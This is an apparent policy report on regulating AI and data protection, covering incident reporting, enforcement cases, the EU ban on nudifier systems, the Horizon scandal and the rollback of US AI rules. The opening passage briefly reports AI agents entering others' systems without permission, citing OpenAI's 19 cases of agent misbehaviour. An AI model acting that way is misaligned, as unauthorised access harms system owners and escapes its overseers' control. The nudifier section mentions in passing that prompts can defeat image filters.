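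Existing rules are poorly suited to cases where an AI agent enters someone else's system without permission. Breach laws such as the GDPR require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation may not know that anyone has entered its systems. SB 53 would probably not cover a breach that injured nobody. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a developer that learns its agent has entered a system without permission to tell the system's owner within a few days. The notice could be short, because the owner needs to know only how the agent got in and what it did.

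OpenAI's 19 cases are not enough to calculate how often its agents misbehave. The company would also have to publish how many tasks the agents carried out and how it searched for problems. A developer that searches less carefully, or publishes nothing, will appear safer. This gives companies a reason to stop disclosing incidents and is the strongest argument for applying the same reporting duty to all of them.

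Confidentiality can help too. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports of mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report unintentional violations. AI regulators could offer similar protection for reports of near misses, which Article 73 does not cover, while keeping reports of serious harm compulsory.

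### Cheaper reports

Much of the effort of reporting comes from describing the same event several times. Suppose an attack on an AI system that helps run a power grid cuts off electricity and exposes customer data. The grid operator may have to report to the cybersecurity and data protection authorities, and the AI system's provider to the authority for the AI Act. The Commission's portal would not have accepted the AI Act report, because the AI Act is not on its list of laws. Adding the Act would save more work as AI incidents become more common.

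Authorities that receive reports of data breaches and AI incidents could agree on a common first page with the date, the system, the number of people affected, the harm and the suspected cause. Each authority could then ask for further details only if it intends to act on them, so a company would not have to write a long report during an emergency. Similarly, only seven of the 29 items in the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents are mandatory.

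For breaches below the new GDPR threshold, regulators could replace individual reports with a yearly count by cause and number of people affected. Organisations could compile the count from records they already have to keep. On the Commission's figures, a company with ten small breaches a year would spend €1,000–5,000 on individual reports. If the yearly count took an hour at €40, it would spend €40 instead. The regulator could still see whether all ten breaches came from the same software.

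## Bans, fines and regulators' orders

An incident report prevents further harm only if someone acts on it. A regulator can fine the organisation responsible, order it to change a system or ban it from using one. The rules regulators rely on in these cases suggest which requirements matter most, although the cases that become public are not a random sample.

### Which rules regulators relied on

A substantive rule limits what an organisation may do, for example by banning deception or requiring a legal basis for using people's data. A procedural rule requires it to inform people, assess risks or keep records. The table separates the two kinds of rule for eleven well-known cases.

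| Case | Harm or risk | Substantive breach | Procedural breach | Remedy and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, Italy and UK, 2022 | Face search engine built from people's online photos | No legal basis | Failure to inform people | Italy: €20 million and deletion order, both ignored as of spring 2025. UK: £7.5 million, still in the courts |
| Foodinho, Italy, 2021 | Software ranked couriers and could cut off their work | Excessive data; no proper human review | Poor notice; no impact assessment | €2.6 million; a Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's top court overturned that ruling in 2023 |
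| Mercadona, Spain, 2021 | Supermarkets scanned every shopper's face to find a few banned people | No legal basis | Poor notice; inadequate impact assessment | €2.5 million, paid early at a discount |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | ChatGPT trained on personal data and open to children | No identified legal basis; no age check | Poor notice; unreported data breach | €15 million; annulled in 2026 |
| Replika, Italy, 2025 | Companion chatbot open to children | No legal basis; no age check | Poor notice | €5 million and order to comply; no appeal ruling reported |
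| Snap, UK, 2023 | Chatbot popular with teenagers | None | Suspected inadequate risk assessment | Closed in 2024 after Snap redid the assessment |
| Rite Aid, US, 2023 | Face recognition wrongly marked customers as shoplifters | Unfair practice | Breach of an earlier order on data security | Five-year ban on face recognition; the chain closed in 2025 |
| iTutorGroup, US, 2023 | Software rejected older job applicants | Age discrimination | None | $365,000 settlement |
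| DoNotPay, US, 2025 | Company sold an untested "robot lawyer" | Deception | None | $193,000 and ban on unsupported claims; in force |
| Rytr, US, 2024 | Software wrote customer reviews on demand | Unfair practice; helping others deceive | None | Ban on the review tool; withdrawn in 2025 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, US, 2026 | Safety incidents | No finding yet | No finding yet | Inquiry open |

Excluding the open inquiry, nine of the ten cases rested at least partly on a substantive rule, and six of those nine also included a procedural breach. Only the Snap case was purely procedural, and it ended without a penalty. A random sample of decisions might contain many more small fines for missing notices.

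The Replika decision is typical of the European cases. According to the EDPB news item *AI*, the Italian authority found that Luka, the chatbot's maker, had broken the GDPR's rules on legal basis, informing users and designing a service to protect their data. The authority also reserved the right to investigate separately whether Luka had a legal basis for developing the underlying AI model.

### Do procedural duties make substantive cases possible?

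Regulators may cite procedural breaches because they are easier to prove. An official can see that a privacy notice is missing by opening a website, but may have to inspect a company's systems to show that it misused data. If the missing documents also help prove the misuse, the duty to write them is a supporting requirement.

The OpenAI case fits this explanation well. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and the Italian authority, the Garante, faulted OpenAI for not having identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). It was easier to show that OpenAI had not chosen a legal basis than to show that none could exist.

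The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also centered on missing precautions. The FTC accused the company of failing to test its face recognition for accuracy, check image quality or train staff properly. It relied partly on these failures to argue that Rite Aid had treated customers unfairly, although no US law specifically required such tests.

Other cases needed no internal documents. Clearview advertised its face search engine openly. An applicant exposed iTutorGroup's software by submitting two applications that were identical except for the birth date. The company rejected the first and offered an interview for the second.

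The explanation is therefore only partly right. If procedural breaches were mainly a shortcut, regulators would probably rely on them alone more often. Regulators may add these breaches because proving them takes little extra work once an investigation is under way. Researchers could test this by counting how many substantive findings in a random sample of decisions depended on a legally required document.

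Procedural duties can also be useful before anyone has shown harm. In the Snap case, the British regulator questioned whether the company had properly assessed the risks its chatbot posed to children. Snap then wrote a more thorough assessment and showed that it had taken precautions. But nobody has measured whether teenagers were safer as a result.

### Why Italy's fine on OpenAI failed

Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU office in one country answers mainly to that country's authority, even for its conduct elsewhere in the EU. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act. In March 2023, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, with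 clearer information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024. By then, Ireland's authority had recognised an Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU office. The Court of Rome ruled in March 2026 that the case had therefore passed to Ireland, and annulled the €15 million fine. The court did not examine the alleged breaches, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) calls the Garante's findings "difficult to contest on the merits", although its author had questioned the size of the fine.

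The emergency order led OpenAI to change its product within weeks, while the fine failed after more than a year in court. OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway, but it had a strong reason to make them quickly because it could not serve Italian users until it did. An order that keeps a product off the market puts immediate pressure on a company, which can delay paying a fine by appealing. Such an order can also do more damage than a fine if the regulator is wrong, because customers lose the service before a court has looked at the case.

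### Do fines deter?

A company that weighs up whether to break a rule might compare the savings with the expected fine:

expected fine = chance of a fine × chance that the regulator collects it × amount

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases across Europe ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB data that PPC Land cites. If a company could save €1 million by breaking the law and faced a 1.3% chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed €77 million to make obeying cheaper. The GDPR allows fines that large only for companies with more than about €1.9 billion in yearly turnover. This calculation exaggerates the problem for serious breaches, since the 1.3% includes trivial and unfounded complaints, but it also leaves out breaches that no authority hears about.

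Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, carried out 244 inspections and issued two fines totalling €47,000. It blames slow procedures that require paper originals, and has asked parliament to change them. Small authorities may therefore need simpler procedures as much as more staff.

Ireland's data protection authority issues the largest fines, but the campaign group noyb claimed in 2025 that the authority had collected only 0.6% of them. Much of the rest was under appeal, so the figure mainly measures delay and does not show how much companies will eventually pay. Delay still weakens deterrence. In January 2025, an EU court ruled against the Irish authority over its refusal to investigate part of a complaint about Meta made on the GDPR's first day, nearly seven years earlier.

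Orders against Clearview are harder to enforce because the company is based in the United States. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* reports that all five authorities that received complaints from the group and its partners found Clearview's practices unlawful, and that France imposed an extra penalty when the company ignored its order. Three years after Italy's decision, Clearview had neither paid its fine nor deleted Italians' data, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. The Italian authority was asking US officials to help it notify the company.

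The British case has moved slowly for a different reason. A tribunal first accepted Clearview's argument that UK data protection law did not cover its work for foreign police forces. A higher tribunal rejected that argument in October 2025, but RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes that the tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand. In December 2025 the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) added that Clearview had permission to appeal again. A GDPR fine is a much weaker threat to a company with no staff, property or customers in Europe than to Mercadona, which has shops in Spain and paid early to get a 20% discount.

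### Who does the enforcing

According to industry commentary cited by PPC Land, the Irish data protection authority has 175 staff, or one for every 31,000 Irish residents. It supervises companies such as Google and Meta on behalf of all 450 million people in the EU, or about 2.6 million per employee.

The AI omnibus could create a similar bottleneck by giving the AI Office many more systems to supervise. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the Commission should give the office enough permanent expert staff, but set no number. In estimating savings, the Commission assumed that this central team would be smaller than the national ones it replaces. If the office opens fewer investigations as a result, some of the saving comes from weaker enforcement. As a check on delay, the omnibus gives the office four months to answer national authorities that ask it to act against a system, and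 to explain any refusal.

There is little direct evidence on how enforcement affects compliance with AI rules. The closest is a study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, which found that websites reduced their use of outside technology companies after the GDPR. The fall was brief overall but lasted for advertising companies, the category regulators had scrutinised most. This suggests that regulators' scrutiny affects compliance, although advertising differs from the other categories in many ways.

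The evidence from workplace safety is much stronger. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state chose at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it did not choose. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Inspections of AI systems may achieve less, because an inspector can see a missing saw guard more easily than bias in a hiring tool.

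Publicity can extend a penalty's effect to other companies. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that a single press release about serious safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. A publicized fine might therefore deter other companies before anyone pays it, but probably not companies that expect never to pay.

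### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has no general federal AI law to enforce, so it relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had begun the investigation that summer. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

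The demands reportedly run to more than 50 pages each. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. In a deception case, the FTC could use the marketing materials to compare a company's promises about safety with what it did. It used the same method against the period-tracking app Flo. California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework could make such cases easier by putting their promises in writing.

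Regulators can therefore act against AI companies under existing law, without any AI-specific duty. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, which is one reason Rite Aid received a ban but no fine. The agency also has to investigate after the event, and it depends heavily on records that the companies chose to keep.

### Enforcing without proof of harm

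Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews from very little input. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature likely had no use except to deceive people, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature.

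In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew the settlement order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under a White House plan to review orders that burden AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC argued that the original complaint had not shown that anyone published a false review, that Rytr knew of any deception or that consumers were likely to suffer substantial harm. The feature also had a legitimate use, since a real customer could edit a draft before posting it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had argued in 2024 that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

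The FTC was right that the complaint lacked important evidence that anyone had published the reviews Rytr generated. A review does no harm until someone publishes it, and the agency could have searched shopping websites for Rytr's text. Fake reviews remain illegal under a separate FTC rule, so the order added protection only if stopping the tool prevented deception that the rule would have missed.

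The comparison with pencils is weaker. Few customers need thousands of reviews, and a company that sees one account produce that many has reason to ask why. The FTC also did not estimate the order's burden on Rytr or its users, so its evidence of that burden was no more precise than the original complaint's evidence of harm. The case supports requiring better evidence before a regulator bans a tool with legitimate uses, but it does not show that regulators should always wait until someone has been harmed.

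### The ban on nudifiers

The EU took the opposite approach to nudifiers, which are AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Users soon produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026). Authorities almost immediately opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR.

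The AI omnibus bans such systems, along with those that produce child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to produce the banned material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse.

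The measures can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. If users of an ordinary image generator discover a prompt that defeats its filter, the provider has not automatically broken the law, but it must respond once it learns of the problem. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards would probably count as a significant technical modification.

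This test partly addresses AlgorithmWatch's (2026) warning during the negotiations that a ban could make open-source developers liable for misuse by others even if they had taken reasonable precautions. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that corrective measures should take account of how a provider releases its system, including as open source. It is still unclear what a developer can reasonably do about copies that people have already downloaded.

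An authority does not have to prove that someone published the output, unlike in the Rytr case. The difference is reasonable because making a realistic sexual image of someone without their consent already violates their privacy, while an unpublished review deceives nobody.

### Why a simplification law added a ban

Spain proposed the ban during the Council's negotiations. In comments from February 2026, published in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding anything that might delay the omnibus, including new bans.

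Parliament and the Council justified the ban partly as a way to clarify providers' obligations, but they probably put it in the omnibus mainly because that was faster. The omnibus already amended the AI Act and had to pass before August, so lawmakers could add a ban without waiting for a separate proposal. They therefore added it without a full impact assessment, as they had done when cutting other duties. The harm was much better documented than for the AI literacy duty, for example, but nobody had estimated how much of it the ban would prevent.

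Existing law already covered part of the problem. The Garante Privacy (2026) warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and the nudifier Clothoff that making and sharing such images without consent could be a crime and could seriously breach data protection law. X also restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, months before lawmakers adopted the ban. The ban may therefore add little for a large company under investigation in several countries.

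The ban could add more against companies whose whole business is nudification. An authority can act against the tool itself, without first finding a victim or tracing an image. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* (2026) compares the ban with US and UK takedown rules, which instead deal with images that someone has already posted.

The ban has two gaps. It covers images of adults only if they realistically show intimate parts or sexual activity, but many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. It also applies to users only if they are deployers, which under the AI Act excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes such an image of a classmate at home could be pursued only under criminal or other law, though the provider could still be liable under the ban.

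Enforcement will also be uneven. The AI Office can supervise Grok inside X, and a large company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. A small nudifier site with hidden owners outside the EU can ignore a fine, as Clearview did. EU product safety law lets authorities order restrictions on access to a website if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. This may be more useful against such a site than a fine.

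Researchers can test the safeguards legally with photos of adults who have given explicit consent. They could try the same prompts on the main image generators every few months, inside and outside the EU, and count how many produce banned types of images. For the dedicated sites, they could compare changes in visits from EU countries with changes in visits from elsewhere.

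## What happened after earlier requirements were removed

The most direct way to find out whether a requirement prevents harm is to remove it and see whether harm rises. Governments have done this several times, but the results are usually hard to interpret because governments often change other rules at the same time and seldom measure the harm beforehand. Two older European removals have had time to show consequences, while most of the recent American ones, such as the loosening of the crash-reporting order for automated driving, have not.

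### Notifying the regulator of data processing

Under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, an organisation generally had to notify its national authority before it processed personal data by computer. The notification had to include its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, any planned transfers outside the EU and a general description of its security measures. The authority published most of this in a register. Countries could exempt low-risk processing, and Germany let companies skip notification if they appointed an internal data protection officer.

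In May 2018, the GDPR ended the general duty to notify regulators of personal data processing. According to Recital 89 of its preamble, it did so because notification created administrative and financial burdens and "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". In 2012, the European Commission estimated that notification cost businesses €130 million a year.

The British register shows why extensive notification achieved little. It had more than 400,000 entries, and the regulator offered standard descriptions for each type of business, so one solicitor's entry looked much like another's. Reading every entry for five minutes would have taken about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 officials, who would have learned little about how one firm's use of data differed from that of similar firms.

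Lawmakers replaced the notification duty with other requirements. Many organisations now keep an internal record of their processing, which the authority can demand, and risky processing requires a DPIA. Notification fees had paid for the British regulator's data protection work, a function unrelated to the information on the form, so Britain kept a yearly fee.

The prediction that people would lose little protection seems to have held. The EU's data protection authorities, which received the notifications, had suggested simplifying or reducing them as early as 2009, and have not campaigned to bring them back. But no study appears to have measured the effect of the removal, and a small loss could have been hidden by the much larger fines and general duty to report breaches that the GDPR introduced on the day the notifications ended. The result also depends on the requirements that replaced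 notification, including internal records, so it does not show that governments can safely cut those records too, as the Commission proposed in 2025 for more companies.

The removal of the EU's 1995 duty to notify regulators of data processing is weak evidence against the AI Act's register of systems that providers judge not high-risk. The 1995 duty covered nearly all computer processing of personal data, while the AI register should be short enough for a small team to check.

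### Proof that a computer was working

In 2000, England and Wales repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Under that section, a party could rely on a computer record in court only if it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the record inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

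The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repeal in 1997. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, sets out its five reasons:

- Most errors came from wrong data that people had entered, which section 69 did not address.
- As computers became more complex, the proof was getting harder to supply.
- Someone who received a printout from another organisation could not vouch for that organisation's computer.
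- Experts could rely on computer results without meeting the same test.
- A court had excluded a breath-test result because the device's clock was wrong, although the House of Lords, then the highest court, later reversed that ruling.

Parliament repealed the section and did not replace it. According to the explanatory notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, courts now presume that a computer was working. If there is evidence that it may not have been, the party relying on the record must prove that it was.

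The Law Commission believed that this arrangement "would work fairly", according to the Law Gazette. The home secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that the Commission's proposals on hearsay, which included this one, would simplify the law and let courts admit more evidence (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 1998 vol 322 c725W*).

The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, was one of the organisations that asked for repeal. In letters to the Law Commission, it called the requirements "far too strict" and complained that they could hamper prosecutions (Post Office, 1995). It explained that a sub-postmaster, who runs a local branch, was often the only person able to confirm that the branch computer had worked, so without a confession or other direct evidence, the Post Office might be unable to prove theft or false accounting.

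From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. One fault made a branch's accounts appear to balance while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which the sub-postmaster was liable. Christie notes that users could not have detected it. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) reports that courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015. Some lost their homes or went to prison. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

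### Would the old rule have stopped the prosecutions?

The convictions of sub-postmasters closely followed the repeal of section 69, but the Horizon software came into use at almost the same time. Comparing the years before and after therefore cannot separate the effect of the repeal from that of the software. Scottish courts also convicted sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence, although section 69 had never applied in Scotland.

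Elkington argues that the old rule was too easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1992), the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for a shop's tills. In the breath-test case, the judges added that section 69 required proof only that the computer had processed its information properly, not that the record was true. Fujitsu could surely have found an employee to confirm that about Horizon. In the 2019 civil trial over the system, a Fujitsu employee submitted a statement with a standard paragraph affirming that Horizon had been operating properly, in wording very close to section 69. If the law had still required such a paragraph, the requirement might well have become paperwork.

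Capture, an older Post Office program, offers a more direct test. The Post Office introduced it in 1992 to replace handwritten accounts in smaller branches, and it also appears to have produced false shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, describes one prosecution in *Owen, Patricia*. Patricia Owen pleaded not guilty to five counts of theft, and a court convicted her in June 1998, while section 69 was still in force. According to the CCRC, a report her solicitors had commissioned the year before found several faults in Capture that users might not notice.

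Stephen Marston, another sub-postmaster who used Capture, spent about £23,000 of his savings covering unexplained losses. He assumed the mistakes were his and pleaded guilty on advice that this could keep him out of prison. A rule about which evidence a court may hear does little for defendants who plead guilty, as Marston and many Horizon defendants did, because they never contest the evidence.

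The Post Office's letters are the best evidence that section 69 still had an effect after *Shephard* had supposedly made it a formality. Almost three years after that ruling, the Post Office still found the section an obstacle. The rule therefore probably blocked or discouraged some prosecutions, though nobody knows how many of the people who avoided prosecution were innocent. It might have mattered less for Horizon, because Fujitsu ran that system centrally and could supply witnesses, whereas the Post Office's concern in 1995 was computers that only the accused had used.

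The Law Commission's reasoning was weak even if the old rule was weak too. The Commission relied on the legal scholar Colin Tapper for two of its five points, but Christie shows that Tapper was criticising the separate rules for civil cases, partly because they were too lax. Tapper considered the position in criminal cases satisfactory. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and colleagues (2020) reject both section 69 and the presumption because neither matches how software behaves. A program can work correctly most days and fail only when a user does certain things in an unusual order.

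The Post Office's failure to investigate or disclose evidence that might have cleared the defendants better explains the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found these failures so serious that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court", according to the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*. A defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence that Horizon was faulty, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The Law Commission had removed one check, section 69, because it assumed that another, disclosure, would work. Section 69 was probably too weak to have prevented many of the convictions by itself, but without it, defendants depended entirely on a prosecutor that withheld the records.

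### What should replace the presumption

The presumption was still in force in March 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on it until April 2025. The ministry did not want to restore section 69 unchanged, because it could now cover every text message and social media post. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or fraud alerts, and excluding what a device merely records, such as photographs. This line is hard to draw. The ministry also proposed to exclude breathalyser readings, although software calculates them.

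Elkington considers such a division unworkable. She would rather make it a crime to withhold evidence collected for a prosecution, and have judges warn juries about digital evidence as they already do about eyewitnesses. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment containing a new admissibility test, which its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that peers in the House of Lords debate on 10 March expected the government to change court procedure and leave the presumption alone. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could challenge a computer record without proper access to the system that produced it.

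Any reform that requires prosecutors to prove a complex program is free of faults will probably fail as section 69 did. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's records of known errors. A prosecutor could do this without proving that the program had no faults. Fujitsu kept such records for Horizon, and they would have been far more useful to defendants than a signed statement that the computer worked.

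The courts may soon say more about what happened under the old rule. When the CCRC referred Marston's case, it had received 37 applications about pre-Horizon convictions. It had referred three, rejected eight and was still reviewing 25. The Post Office is contesting the Capture appeals, and a judge thought a full hearing unlikely before 2027, according to Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*.

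### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order, signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Most of its other provisions were instructions to federal agencies, and many agencies had already carried them out by the time it was revoked.

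Trump's supporters predicted that revocation would free companies to innovate, while critics expected the government to lose early information about dangerous models. Neither prediction has had a fair test. AI was already advancing quickly before the order was revoked, so its very rapid progress since then doesn't show that revocation helped. The Commerce Department had collected some information from developers, but its proposed rule for quarterly reports was unfinished when the order ended, so there was no established reporting system to compare with what followed.

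California and the EU have since imposed similar duties on many of the same developers, which makes any effect of the revocation harder to detect. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 subpoenas show that a federal agency can still get safety records by opening an investigation. An investigation is slower than routine reporting, but the reports under Biden's order went to a different department and might never have reached the commission.

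### What the Trump administration kept for federal agencies

The government's rules for its own AI are more informative because officials had to decide which safeguards to keep. A 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affects people's safety or rights. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. The table compares the main provisions, leaving out exceptions for national security.

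| Safeguard | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer and governance board | Required | Kept |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| Risk categories | Two: safety-impacting and rights-impacting | Merged into one: high-impact |
| Impact assessment | Required | Kept, with an analysis of costs |
| Testing before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Kept |
| Independent evaluation | Separate requirement | Kept as a review within the impact assessment |
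| Monitoring during use | Required | Kept |
| Human oversight and staff training | Required | Kept |
| Assessing and reducing discrimination | Separate requirement | Dropped; the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Consulting the people affected | Required for rights-impacting AI | Weakened to seeking feedback where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
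| Human review or appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI | Kept |
| Choice to opt out of AI | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Stopping AI that breaks the rules | Required | Kept |
| Reporting and publishing waivers | Required | Kept |

An administration hostile to AI regulation therefore kept most of the list. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* quotes the law professor Dennis Hirsch, who found "more overlap than I expected", and cites another expert who thought the single risk category would be much easier for agencies to apply. This simplification need not reduce protection, as long as the new category covers the same systems.

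The overlap is evidence that officials found these practices useful or at least tolerable, but it doesn't show whether they prevent harm. Some structures may have survived because they already existed. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies' own staff also do the work these practices require, so the administration had less reason to cut them than to cut rules that companies complain about.

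The most questionable cut is the requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision that harmed them. The administration kept their right to appeal, but people who don't know that software contributed to a refusal have little reason to question the software. Notice would support their appeals, much as access to Horizon's error records would have supported those of sub-postmasters. Other laws still require many agencies to explain why they refused benefits, but the explanation need not mention AI.

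Nobody has compared outcomes under the two memos, and the old one is a poor baseline because its minimum practices took effect only in December 2024 and agencies had obtained extensions for many of their systems. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document compliance with the new practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The Federation of American Scientists warns that small agencies, including some whose tools most affect poor communities, may struggle to build these safeguards themselves. If they struggle, people could end up with less protection even though the required practices look almost the same.

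### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado cut back its AI law before it took effect. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They could not agree on changes, and in a 2025 special session they only postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

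Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies had warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado. xAI then sued, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing its AI act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

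Colorado's new AI law drops the general duty to take reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it also drops the risk-management programmes. Companies will still have to keep records and tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and a federal pre-emption law could still displace it.

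The original act was repealed before it applied, so the repeal cannot show whether companies would have left Colorado or whether impact assessments would have protected anyone. Companies that prepared for it may have changed their systems anyway, but nobody has published a count. The repeal also cannot be read as a judgement on the duties themselves, because legislators had to deal with a court order from the lawsuit.

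Colorado and the federal government made almost opposite choices. Federal agencies must assess their AI systems but need not tell the people affected that AI was involved, while Colorado requires companies to tell people but does not require the assessments. Researchers could compare the two kinds of duty by measuring, for instance, the number of appeals per thousand adverse decisions, how many appeals succeed, and whether successful appeals lead to changes in the system. Government benefits and private loans differ in many ways, so the comparison would be more useful if researchers also collected figures from before January 2027 and from neighbouring states.

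### Disclosure for AI in health software

The last American example is a disclosure rule whose removal has only been proposed. Since the start of 2025, developers of certified health software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool they supply with the software, such as how they built, tested and maintained the tool. The federal government calls this disclosure a model card. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

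The federal health technology office, ONC, has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model cards completely. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* lists this among changes to 41 of 60 certification criteria, of which 34 would be abolished and seven revised. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and White House policy on deregulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT* reports a predicted saving of 1.4 million hours of compliance work, but that figure covers the whole package and doesn't separate out the model cards.

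In a letter on the HTI-5 proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. In August, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule and warned that it would weaken oversight. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change to the AI criterion would apply as soon as the final rule takes effect, so hospitals would have no transition period.

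ONC is right that nobody has shown that the cards improve care. But the cards had been compulsory for only about a year when ONC proposed to drop the requirement. That is very little time for hospitals to change which tools they choose and for anyone to measure the result. The lack of evidence is a reason to study the cards, particularly since developers have already prepared them.

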